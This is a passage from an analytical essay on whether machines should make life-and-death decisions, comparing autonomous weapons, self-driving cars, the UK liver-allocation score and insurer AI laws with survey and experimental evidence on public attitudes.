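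The 1997 treaty would ban the new mine too, since it bans any mine designed to explode when a person is present, near or touching it. A mine that worked perfectly would make this ban look perverse, but it would have to recognise more than uniforms. A soldier walking home across the field the day after a ceasefire looks just as he did the day before, so the mine would have to detect that the war was over. A ship's crew can switch off a Phalanx when the danger has passed, whereas a mine may lie armed in the ground for decades.

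## Medical AI that allocates scarce care

The claim that machines must not make life-or-death decisions clearly covers transplant lists. When one liver becomes available and ten people need it, software ranks them. Their doctors know them by name, and some of those near the bottom will die waiting. But they die of their disease, and nobody wants them dead. Anyone who means the claim literally, and not just as an objection to machines that kill, should want doctors to rank the patients instead.

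Surveys usually ask about medical AI in general, or about diagnosis or surgery, and rarely about allocation. Horowitz and colleagues, for example, asked about autonomous surgery. A program that looks for cancer in a scan serves one patient, and if it never made a mistake it would harm nobody. A robot surgeon can injure a patient directly, but she agreed to the operation and stands to gain from it. A perfectly accurate allocation system would still leave some people to die, because there are too few organs. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found more support for AI that assists people, as in diagnosis, than for AI that seems to replace their judgement. A transplant ranking that surgeons can decline to follow partly assists them and partly seems to replace their judgement.

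### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

In March 2018 the UK began ranking most adults who need a new liver by how much they would gain from it. The ranking applies to livers from donors whom doctors have declared dead because their brain stem has stopped working. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group looked for the system that would leave the fewest people dying on the list and give patients the longest survival after joining it. In 2014 it recommended ranking by transplant benefit, which became the Transplant Benefit Score:

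score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Statistical models, fitted to the records of earlier patients, estimate both figures for the next five years. They use 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and type of disease, and 6 about the donor, such as age and diabetes. A patient therefore gets a new score for every liver. An offer works roughly as follows.

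1. The most urgent patients come first, in the order in which they joined the list. A few small groups follow, such as children with a rare liver cancer.
2. If none of them takes the liver, the software makes a random draw. There is a 90% chance that the liver goes to the main list and a 10% chance that it goes to a smaller one, for patients with less common reasons for needing a transplant, such as unbearable itching.
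3. On the main list, the software leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and ranks the others by score, taking blood group into account. On the smaller list, patients go by waiting time.
4. The service offers the liver to the patient at the top, and that patient's hospital has 45 minutes to accept or decline.

The software calculates scores to five decimal places. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number gets the offer.

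Doctors decide who joins the list, and the surgeon decides whether to accept a particular liver, and often declines. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, patients who were offered any livers by name typically received two offers, and one patient received 34. Of the 4,419 livers that went to the main list, surgeons accepted and transplanted 2,389 for a named patient.

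*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer people died waiting in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Later results are less impressive. Before 2018, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years.

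### Why younger patients object

The score counts only five years because the service lacked longer-term data when it designed the scheme. The table uses invented figures to show how this can affect two patients.

| | Rosa, 28 | George, 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over five years without a transplant | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| Expected survival over five years with this liver | 4.6 years | 4.2 years |
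| Score | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 32 | 11 |

George gets the liver, although Rosa would gain almost three times as many years. She scores lower because young people tend to survive longer without a transplant, and because the score leaves out nearly all of the extra life she would have with one.

In 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups criticised the five-year limit. (PSC is a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties.) The groups quoted a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that some older patients too well to qualify for the list would outscore many severely ill younger patients. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, described being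 too ill to do anything except nap on the sofa.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied, reasonably, that it has to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible. After 2018 more livers went to older patients, and although younger patients waited longer than older ones, death rates on the list became similar across age groups. But that answers only part of the complaint, because the score doesn't account for how much patients suffer while they wait.

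A review committee accepted much of the criticism. In *NLOS*, its response to the committee's draft report of September 2025, PSC Support welcomed the proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, base the score on need, let patients appeal and provide a tool for calculating scores. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critical 2024 study, would help to lead the changes. At the start of 2026, the redesign had therefore been agreed but not built, and the policy still ranked patients by benefit and used their age. PSC Support complained that some earlier changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years, so replacing the scheme may take a while.

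### Would a simpler formula or a human do better?

American doctors have long ranked liver patients with a formula called MELD, which originally needed only three blood tests:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine reflects how well the kidneys work, bilirubin how well the liver clears waste, and INR how slowly the blood clots. A patient with values of 1.5, 4 and 1.8 scores 22. Anyone with a calculator can check this. The formula measures only how urgently someone needs a liver, not how long the liver would help. If a hospital thinks a patient is more urgent than the score suggests, it can ask a national board of reviewers for an exception, as OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* describes. (OPTN is the American organ-sharing network.)

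The simpler formula was also unfair to women. They usually have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine, which made them look healthier than they were. A version introduced in 2023 gives women extra points to correct for this. The formula's simplicity did not prevent the fault, but it probably made it easier to find.

If a clerk worked out every British score by hand, Rosa would wait just as long and have the same complaint. The UK's old rules for heart transplants are a real example. They put children behind adults when the donor was 16 or older, and children waited about five times as long. After protests from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced in December 2026 that children would get much higher priority, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). People were angry about the rule,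 which would have been just as unfair if applied by hand.

Doctors still choose who gets some livers. About a quarter of British liver transplants since 2018 have used organs from donors whose hearts had stopped, and these go to a hospital, which picks the patient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients who do badly under the score. Its members seem to want room for judgement when a rule doesn't suit them, which is compatible with letting software rank patients.

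Unguided human judgement has a poor record too. In 1962 *Life* magazine described a Seattle committee that chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis. Most members had no medical training, and the committee considered patients' income, education and even churchgoing. Many readers were appalled, though no machine was involved.

One complaint applies particularly to fitted models. The British working group chose a goal, and the models derived the weight of age from old records, so nobody in the group decided that George should come before Rosa. A written rule can also have unintended effects, but its authors had to write down that children came second. Officials can correct a model's results, but they have to notice them first. They updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 they removed the effect of being in hospital from the calculation for patients without cancer.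 For eight days in 2019, an untested software change had also altered which patients received named offers.

### Software may approve but not refuse

Some American laws treat refusing care differently from granting it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The law does not require human review for approvals. Arizona and Texas passed similar laws in 2025.

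Letting software approve care by itself but requiring a person to confirm refusals resembles the view that a weapon may hold fire by itself but needs a person's permission to shoot. The usual reason for treating approvals and refusals differently is that a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, while a wrongful refusal can kill a patient. The strength of this reason depends on how often the software is wrong, but having a person confirm refusals can protect patients even if that person makes more mistakes than the software.

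Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 5% of valid requests, and a doctor who reviews those recommendations wrongly agrees with a fifth of them. Only 1% of valid requests are then refused, because both the software and the doctor must err. A doctor who wrongly refused a fifth of valid requests when working alone would do far worse than the software, but would still be useful as a second check. The same argument supports having a person confirm each shot by an autonomous weapon, if there is time.

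Human review works only if the reviewer's judgement is independent of the software's. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software had already flagged the requests, and the doctors could sign off on refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the description, saying the system sped up payment for routine tests. A person who agrees with the software in a second adds almost no independent judgement, like the Patriot crew that had only the computer's classification to go on. California's requirement to consider the patient's own history is therefore more important than its requirement that a human make the decision.

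Requiring a human decision for refusals but not for approvals would not work for organs, because offering the liver to George also means refusing it to Rosa. Every offer would need a human decision too. Insurers also have limited budgets, but approving one patient's scan does not usually take it away from another patient they could name. A law about transplants would have to regulate the whole ranking, for example by requiring people to approve the formula and hear appeals.

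### Experiments on ending life support

People also seem to judge medical machines differently depending on what the machines decide. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor switches off his life support or keeps it on. Participants rated the decision on a seven-point scale.

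When the doctor switched off life support, 628 English-speaking participants rated the decision 0.76 points higher if the doctor was a human than if it was a robot. When the doctor kept life support on, the ratings did not differ significantly. Czech participants showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points. Participants rated the robot lower for ending life support even though, on the whole, they approved of ending it more than continuing it.

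The gap remained even when a person made the final decision. In a further experiment with 1,154 participants, one doctor made a recommendation and another decided, and each could be a human or a machine. Approval for switching off life support was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. Approval for keeping it on hardly varied. A rule that software may only advise might therefore reassure people less than its supporters expect.

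Andy could not say what he wanted, but another experiment, with 830 participants, described a dying patient who was awake and repeatedly asked for help to end his suffering. The doctor either withheld a respirator, removed one, gave risky pain relief that turned out to be fatal, or sedated the patient so deeply that he died. Participants preferred the human doctor in every case except removing the respirator, where the gap of 0.29 points was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract implies that the gap also vanished for lethal injection, but the detailed results show that it remained for the lethal sedation. Even the respirator exception is uncertain, because the experiment found no clear evidence that the size of the gap depended on the treatment. The patient's request may therefore have made less difference than it appears.

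The preference for human doctors is partly about competence. When participants read that the human and the AI were both highly competent, they approved almost equally of either one switching off life support, but they now preferred the human when the decision was to keep it on. In the last experiment, they slightly favoured an AI that could explain its reasoning, though about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy made up for an AI's inability to do so. These objections are contingent, since better machines would meet them. The researchers call the work exploratory because none of their hypotheses held up consistently.

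Nobody else needed Andy's ventilator, so these experiments do not test allocation. Laakasuo and colleagues describe earlier research that comes closer. A human or robot lifeguard could save either two motorboaters who had caused an accident or the one innocent fisherman they had hit. Participants disapproved more when a robot saved the motorboaters than when a human did. Their disapproval depended on whom the robot saved, so they were not objecting only to a robot making the choice.

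### Sparing people the blame

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2022 that machines should take over some of these choices because nobody could then be blamed for them. He means tragic choices, in which every option wrongs or fails someone and none is clearly right. A doctor with one ventilator and two equally deserving patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty for years, and the dead patient's family may hate her.

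Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can pretend the choice was not tragic, which is dishonest. They can accept responsibility, which is admirable but painful, and often leads others to blame them more than is fair. Or they can delegate the choice. Delegating to another person only moves the burden, whereas a machine cannot suffer from it. Danaher concludes that when a machine's decision leaves a responsibility gap, the gap is sometimes a benefit. He accepts that it also has drawbacks, and does not recommend delegating every hard choice.

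Many doctors suffered badly from deciding who would get scarce care during the pandemic, so it is easy to see why they might want AI to decide instead. But Daniel Tigard argued in 2019 that moral distress in medicine has positive value, because it reflects and reinforces people's commitment to what they care about. A hospital where nobody minded who went without a ventilator might also try less hard to buy more ventilators. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant worry more generally that handing decisions to machines could weaken the practice of holding one another responsible. They think this practice works because people are vulnerable to each other's anger and disappointment, which machines are not.

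The liver scheme suggests that Danaher is about half right. Surgeons no longer have to choose between George and Rosa, and can truthfully tell Rosa that they did not rank her fourth. But patients blame NHS Blood and Transplant, whose senior managers receive the review's recommendations and decide what to do about them, according to the British Liver Trust. Doctors can get the relief Danaher wants while officials remain responsible, which is probably better than a responsibility gap. Officials who choose a policy for thousands of patients can take advice, publish their reasons and change their minds, which a doctor at a bedside often cannot do.

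His argument also applies only when the options really are balanced. The five-year limit was a design flaw, and calling its results tragic would have made it easier to leave the limit in place.

### What the four positions imply

Defenders of the parity argument can point out that the liver scheme shares several features that people dislike in autonomous weapons. It has malfunctioned, few patients understand it, and it sorts people by description rather than as individuals. Anyone who accepts the scheme has to give up the claim that machines must never make life-or-death decisions, but may still have a narrower objection to weapons.

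How much the committee settled in advance matters for people who think that no machine should decide who lives or dies. They have little reason to object to the first step of the British scheme, in which the most urgent patients go in order of registration. They have more reason to object to the score, because it settled a moral question about age that nobody had meant it to settle. They could drop most of that objection if a committee examined the weights and took responsibility for them.

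The view that intentional killing is what matters gives no reason to object to either the score or MELD. But it is compatible with objecting to some acts that stop short of killing. An official who adjusted a formula so that a political opponent would never reach the top of the list would be like the relative who withholds a rope to inherit.

Those who appeal to consent and benefit have the strongest case against the liver scheme. Before they fall ill, people might accept a rule that favours older patients, since most hope to grow old. But someone with PSC at 28 already knows she will probably need a transplant while she is young. She is a real counterpart to the hypothetical patient whose genetic condition would always put her last.

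The difference between killing and letting die explains part of this pattern. In Harris's lottery, the state kills a healthy person for her organs, which would be monstrous whether a computer or a committee drew her name. The liver list is far more acceptable because it only lets people die of their disease. This difference explains why the lottery is worse than the list, but not why anyone should object to a machine running either.

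The distinction between killing and letting die is also a poor guide to when people want a human to decide. An insurer that refuses treatment at worst lets a patient die, yet California requires a human to make that decision. Participants in the experiments rated the robot lower for switching off Andy's life support, which doctors usually regard as letting a patient die, and for never giving the dying patient a respirator. People may instead want a human to decide when one decision against a particular person could end her chances. This would explain why the liver list attracts less protest, since a patient who is fourth in line today may be offered the next liver. No experiment described here has tested that explanation.

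Ventilators would provide a good test. Suppose two patients arrive together and software gives the only ventilator to the one more likely to survive. Now suppose the weaker patient has already been on it for a week when the stronger one arrives, and the software reassigns it. Many medical guidelines treat stopping treatment and not starting it as morally equivalent, but some people regard taking the ventilator away as killing. If people objected to the software only in the second case, they might be objecting to a machine killing a patient or to a machine depriving a patient of her last chance. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a case in which the software turns away a patient for whom no other ventilator will become available, so that she loses her last chance without having a ventilator taken from her.

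## What surveys and experiments show

People who object only to machines that kill intentionally should mind a machine's decision much more in war than on the road or in a hospital, while people who object to machines making any life-and-death decision should mind it in all three places. Few studies can distinguish these attitudes, because most cover only one kind of machine. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 29 covered security, 26 healthcare and 10 self-driving vehicles. Only about one in eight was a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly vary details of a question to see how the answers change.

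### The same decision by a person or a machine

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray report nine studies in which they asked Americans and Canadians about decisions in several fields. In the simplest study, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Some then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and the others read that a computer program would. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for the driver or program to make such decisions, whether that driver or program should be the one to make them, and whether the law should forbid it. The average acceptability was 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program.

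Other participants used the same scale for parole, surgery and drone strikes. In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation that carries a 5% risk of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so a doctor or a computer decides to operate. In the military story, a drone over Baghdad spots a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist, and a colonel or a computer decides to fire. The missile misses him and kills four children on their way to school in one version, and kills him and slightly injures a few civilians in the other.

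| Decision | Outcome | Person decides | Machine decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surgery | The boy dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Surgery | The boy recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Drone strike | Success and failure combined | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

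Participants preferred a human decision-maker in every case, even when the operation succeeded, so bad outcomes alone do not explain the preference. They also objected to a program driving a car at least as much as to a computer ordering a strike that failed. This fits a general objection to machines making grave decisions better than an objection to weapons alone.

The sizes of the gaps are less informative than they look. Apart from the two drone outcomes in the last row, each row comes from a separate study with its own scenario. The driving study described no particular crash, so participants could imagine the program doing badly. The results are also from 2018, when few people had ridden in a driverless car and one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian.

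People object to machines making parole decisions even though nobody dies, which is hard to explain if the objection is about killing. They may dislike machines making any important judgement about a person. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not test whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions.

The driving result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that people thought a self-driving car's sacrifice of its passenger was about as moral as a human driver's, because participants in the two studies answered different questions. Someone can think a machine made the right choice and still think a person should have made it.

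### Does it matter that the machine has no mind?

Participants also rated how well each decider could think and plan, and how much it could feel things like pain and fear. On a scale of 1 to 5, the computers scored 2.3 to 2.7 for thinking but only 1.1 to 1.3 for feeling. These low ratings statistically explained part of the gap in acceptability between people and machines, and in several studies nearly all of it. When the surgery succeeded, only the ratings for thinking helped explain the gap.

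This is close to Eggert's argument that moral judgements require someone who can perceive what is at stake and care about it. However, the ratings do not prove that people object because computers lack minds. Someone may rate a computer's ability to think as low because they already dislike the idea of it deciding about surgery.

Bigman and Gray tested the causal claim by letting people hear the medical computer speak. One version had a flat voice and said it had no emotions, while the other had an expressive voice and said it could feel. The expressive version raised the average rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a machine that seems emotional also unsettles people, which cancels out the benefit. It is just as likely that most listeners did not believe the computer. These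 studies also predate chatbots that can discuss a moral dilemma, which have probably raised people's opinion of how well machines think, though perhaps not of what they feel.

### When the machine is more accurate

Bigman and Gray asked another group to choose between the doctor and the computer for Jason's case, to see whether a better record would overcome the aversion. When both had made successful decisions 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. The share was 72% when the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

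Most participants therefore had either no objection or only a pro tanto one, which 20 more successes in every 100 decisions could outweigh. The 28% who still chose the doctor may have had a stronger objection or may not have believed the figures.

The result was different when people rated only one decider. They read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and then that the doctor or computer they were rating succeeded 75% or 95% of the time. The higher rate did not significantly change their ratings. A computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, and a doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94. People who have not compared the two directly may therefore seem to object in principle when a comparison would change their minds. Similarly, people judge equivalent cases more consistently when they see both on one screen. Most opinion surveys ask about machines one at a time, so they probably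 exaggerate how much of the opposition is in principle.

Many people also want a machine's help but want a human to make the final decision. Given three options for Jason's case, 64 out of 100 people chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

Bigman and Gray did not repeat their medical accuracy comparison for drones. If people who switched to the more accurate medical computer still rejected a drone with the same advantage in accuracy, error rates could not explain why they treated the two differently.

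### American support for four kinds of machine

Horowitz and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents imagined that each technology had advanced enough to work with little or no human input, and rated their support for this from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), with a midpoint of 2.5.

| Technology | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
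|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Autonomous surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| Automated cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |

Weapons came last in both years, but only one of the eight averages was above the midpoint. In 2018 cars scored just 0.15 points higher than weapons. The difference grew to 0.38 by 2020, mostly because support for weapons fell. On average, the Americans in these surveys were lukewarm about self-driving cars and somewhat cooler about autonomous weapons.

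Cyber defence is a useful comparison because it is a military system that responds to attacks by itself but does not normally kill anyone. Respondents liked it about as much as the cars and the surgery, so they did not object to all military automation. Whether a system kills seems to matter, although respondents may also have preferred cyber defence because it only defends.

Some of the opposition to autonomous weapons could be outweighed, and some depended on circumstances. In 2020, average support rose to 2.31 when the question described a mission of high importance to national security. Respondents also worried more about the danger of autonomous weapons to civilians than about the safety of any of the other technologies. Ignorance is not a good explanation for the opposition, because people who did better on two quiz questions about machine learning were less supportive of the weapons,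 but not of the other three technologies. However, the questions were hard, and two are too few to measure what somebody knows.

Unlike Bigman and Gray's studies, these surveys did not include a human decision-maker for comparison. Someone who dislikes missiles will give one a low score whether a human or a machine chooses its target. The low average for weapons therefore reflects opinions about weapons as well as opinions about machines.

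The questionnaire also asked whether respondents would support AI making decisions about allocating limited healthcare resources, which is the closest any of these surveys came to asking about transplant lists. Horowitz and colleagues reported no results labelled as answers to this question. They did report figures for willingness to undergo autonomous surgery, but the published questionnaire contains no question about that. Those figures may be mislabelled answers to the allocation question.

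People can also support a technology without trusting it. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, asked Americans about several uses of AI, including armed drones, surgery and self-driving cars. They found that people were often willing to support uses they did not trust, most clearly in police surveillance. These people cannot have considered distrust a sufficient reason to rule out a machine.

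### Do people accept cars because they are used to being driven?

Horowitz and colleagues suggested that people who already let someone else drive them are used to giving up control, so they should find it easier to let a machine drive. This explanation doesn't involve moral principles. In 2020, 42% of people who had never used apps such as Uber and Lyft before the pandemic supported self-driving cars. Among those who had, support was between 62% and 67%, depending on how often they had used them. The link remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, political party and experience with AI.

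If this explanation is right, people may accept self-driving cars more readily than autonomous weapons because they have practice in handing over driving but not killing. However, the detailed results in Horowitz and colleagues' appendix count against it. Each step up in how often people used the apps was associated with 0.185 points more support for self-driving vehicles, but also with 0.146 points more support for autonomous weapons, even though ordering a taxi gives no practice in handing over killing. Frequent users are probably just more comfortable with new technology, or with risk, in ways that the other questions did not measure.

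Two further results do not support the theory. The 123 respondents without a driving licence, who depend on other people to drive them, were only slightly keener on self-driving cars than licence holders, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also expected autonomous surgery to be more popular than self-driving cars, since almost everyone already leaves surgery to someone else, but in 2020 it was not.

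### A principle that most people accept

Early in 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The same respondents rated how appropriate it would be for an AI-controlled defence system to detect and destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

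| Country | Machines should never decide | The defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |

The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place. Only the British average for the defence system was below 4. In the other eight countries, people on average agreed with the principle and mildly approved of a defence system that seems to violate it.

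Some people must have agreed with both statements. In Spain the two average ratings add up to 10.96. Someone who agreed with only one statement could reach at most 11, by giving it a 7 and the other a 4. For nobody to have agreed with both, almost every Spanish respondent would have had to give exactly those ratings. The sum is not exact, because 165 fewer people rated the defence system than the principle, but it is hard to believe that nobody agreed with both.

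They were not necessarily contradicting themselves. "Enemy units" could mean empty vehicles or drones, and a "defence system" may have reminded people of guns that shoot down missiles. Someone might also think a system is under human control if an officer switches it on and can switch it off, even if nobody intervenes before it fires.

The averages for the defence system are probably a little too high. The share of respondents who said they could not assess any of the survey's six military uses of AI ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who opposed autonomous weapons on principle were more likely than others to leave all six unrated, so some of their disapproval is missing from the averages.

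Jungherr and colleagues also examined whether people who held the principle more strongly supported military AI less. They measured principled opposition by combining the statement about life and death with two others, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. This opposition hardly predicted support for the six military uses combined (-0.02), which is reasonable, since one of them was finding evacuation routes, but it did predict lower ratings for the defence system (-0.17).

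That is still a small effect. A person whose opposition was one standard deviation stronger than average rated the system roughly 0.17 points lower on the seven-point scale. How much someone expected AI to benefit society mattered about four times as much. The effect may be small partly because most people agreed with the principle, which leaves little difference between them to explain their ratings. Jungherr and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. They expect the link would be stronger if people were asked about an attacking weapon.

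Also, people who agree that machines should "never" decide do not necessarily object on principle. The survey did not ask whether they would change their minds if the weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Comparing the six uses suggests that people object to the combination of killing and automation more than to either alone. In every country, average ratings were lower for an AI that destroyed enemy units by itself than for one that suggested attack options, with gaps ranging from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. Ratings differed little between an AI that recommended evacuation routes and one that controlled drones to jam enemy communications. People rated the automated jamming at most 0.23 points lower, in the United Kingdom, and slightly higher in four countries.

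This pattern fits two views equally well, that intentional killing is what matters and that no machine should decide who lives or dies. It fits the second because jamming a radio is not a life-and-death decision. The survey would have needed a case about a self-driving car or a transplant list to separate the two views.

### Why averages cannot convict individuals

Suppose 60% of people oppose autonomous weapons and 40% oppose self-driving cars. We can't work out from the 20-point gap how many people have a double standard, because very different groups could produce these totals. The table shows two such groups of 100 people.

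| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose both | 40 | 0 |
| Oppose only weapons | 20 | 60 |
| Oppose only cars | 0 | 40 |
| Oppose neither | 40 | 0 |

In the first group, two thirds of those who oppose the weapons also oppose the cars, while in the second group none of them do. The survey totals are the same for both groups.

Real survey figures give a similar range. In 2020, 31% of Americans supported autonomous weapons and 49.9% supported self-driving cars, according to *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2022), which reports the same surveys as percentages. If everyone who did not support a technology opposed it, between 19% and 50% of respondents opposed the weapons but supported the cars, which is about a quarter to nearly three quarters of the weapons' opponents.

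Each respondent answered both questions, so the researchers could replace this range with an exact number by counting how many people gave each pair of answers. Their articles report only totals and averages.

Even an exact count of the people who oppose autonomous weapons but support self-driving cars would not show how many are inconsistent, because some may object only to intentional killing or think that the cars have been tested better. To find a conflict, researchers need at least three answers from the same person: whether she accepts the principle that machines must never make life-and-death decisions, whether she accepts the weapons, and whether she accepts the cars. Jungherr and colleagues asked about the principle and a weapon but not about cars, while Horowitz and colleagues asked about weapons and cars but not about the principle.

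A person who gives all three answers should also have a chance to explain them. She may have meant "never" loosely, as people do when they say you should never lie. Or she may not think of a car's swerve as a life-and-death decision until someone describes it that way.

### Do people judge machines by their intentions?

The view that intentional killing is what matters assumes that intentions count even when a machine does the killing. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people do not think about machines this way. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared Americans' reactions to dozens of stories in which the same action was taken by either a person or a machine. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

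If that is generally true, people should see little difference between a driverless taxi that swerves into a man to avoid five others and one that rams him to slow itself down. He dies and the five survive either way. People should see a much bigger difference if a human driver did these things.

Other findings fit less well with the theory that outcomes matter more when people judge machines than when they judge humans. If the theory were right, a successful drone strike should have improved people's opinion of the computer more than their opinion of the colonel. In Bigman and Gray's study, success raised average acceptability from 2.37 to 3.08, but the improvement did not differ significantly between the two. It also counts against the theory that people are more outraged by cars that pick their victims by group than by cars that choose at random, since both kill someone.

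The disagreement may arise partly because the researchers measured different things, since judging how wrong an act was differs from judging who should be allowed to make such decisions. Participants may also have been thinking of the engineers when they condemned the cars, because a car that singles out a group suggests that somebody programmed it to.

### An experiment that would isolate intention

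None of these studies separates the effect of the kind of machine from the effect of the kind of death. The decider means to kill someone in their military stories but not in their medical or driving stories. A lower score for the military machine could therefore reflect views about intentional killing, war or weapons. The end-of-life experiments varied the treatment and the decider, but only within medicine.

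A better experiment would independently vary the setting, the role of the death and who decides. In each of the following stories, one innocent man dies and five people live.

| Setting | The death is a side effect | The death is a means |
|---|---|---|
| Road | A taxi swerves around five people and hits a man on the pavement | A taxi whose brakes have failed steers into a man to slow down before it reaches five people |
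| War | A drone destroys an unmanned truck bomb heading for five people, and the blast kills a man nearby | A drone shoots a lorry driver so that his lorry blocks the truck bomb's path |
| Hospital | A patient dies when the hospital diverts his oxygen to five others | The hospital cuts off a patient's oxygen so that his organs can save five others |

Either a person or a machine makes the decision, which gives twelve versions. Every participant reads that the machine makes such decisions as accurately as people do, so that nobody objects just because they expect the machine to make more errors. Each story describes whether the plan requires the man's death and leaves out what the decider wants, so participants do not have to believe that a machine can want anything.

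The important result is the machine penalty, which is how much lower people rate a decision when a machine makes it than when a human does. If people condemn the drone that shoots the lorry driver, that alone does not show that they object to machines, because they would probably condemn a human pilot too. The pattern of penalties should differ depending on which objection people hold.

| What people object to | Where the machine penalty should appear |
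|---|---|
| Machines making any life-and-death decision | In all six stories, by about the same amount |
| Machines killing intentionally | In the three stories where the death is a means |
| Machines making lethal decisions in war | In the two war stories |
| Machines making mistakes | In none of them |

The third pattern would be the best evidence of a double standard, but it would not prove one, because people might think the man on the road benefits from driverless taxis while the man in the war zone gains nothing from the drones. Researchers could test this by adding a war story in which the same drones had protected the man's village for months. They could also make the lorry driver an enemy soldier, to see whether people mind a machine killing someone who is liable to be killed.

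The stories would need trial runs. Participants may not believe that hitting one man would slow a taxi much. In the hospital stories, some will see cutting off oxygen as letting the patient die, and others as killing him. The comparison between the two hospital stories would still be fair, because both raise this problem.

The experiment would also need nearly 3,000 participants. Bigman and Gray aimed for about 120 people for each version of most of their stories. Comparing two machine penalties as precisely as two averages takes about twice as many people per version, or about 240 for each of the twelve versions.

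Each participant should read only one story at first, so that nobody guesses the purpose and tries to appear consistent. Participants could then read the other stories and say whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions. Some will reject this in general but accept the machine that swerves the taxi. The researchers could show these participants their two answers together and ask whether they want to give up the principle, narrow it, change their verdict on the taxi or point to a difference between the cases. They could then count how many people chose each option.

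## What each view implies for other decisions handed to advanced AI

Governments could let advanced AI make many grave decisions besides those about cars, battlefields or organ transplants. An AI might decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response to sensor reports of incoming missiles. A police robot might decide whether to shoot a man who is pointing a gun at a hostage. When electricity demand exceeds supply, an AI running the grid might cut power to some districts to prevent a total collapse, and people there who depend on ventilators at home may die. Another AI might set priorities in an epidemic, such as which age group gets the first vaccines.

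The table shows what each position implies if the AI has no aims of its own and, except in the parity column, makes no more mistakes than people do.

| Decision | Weapons and cars stand or fall together | No machine should decide who lives or dies | Intentional killing requires a human judgement | Consent, benefit and shared risk matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | Allow only with evidence that nobody can get | Very strong objection | Strong objection, though attacking a city is wrong whoever decides | Objection, unless people in every country are safer |
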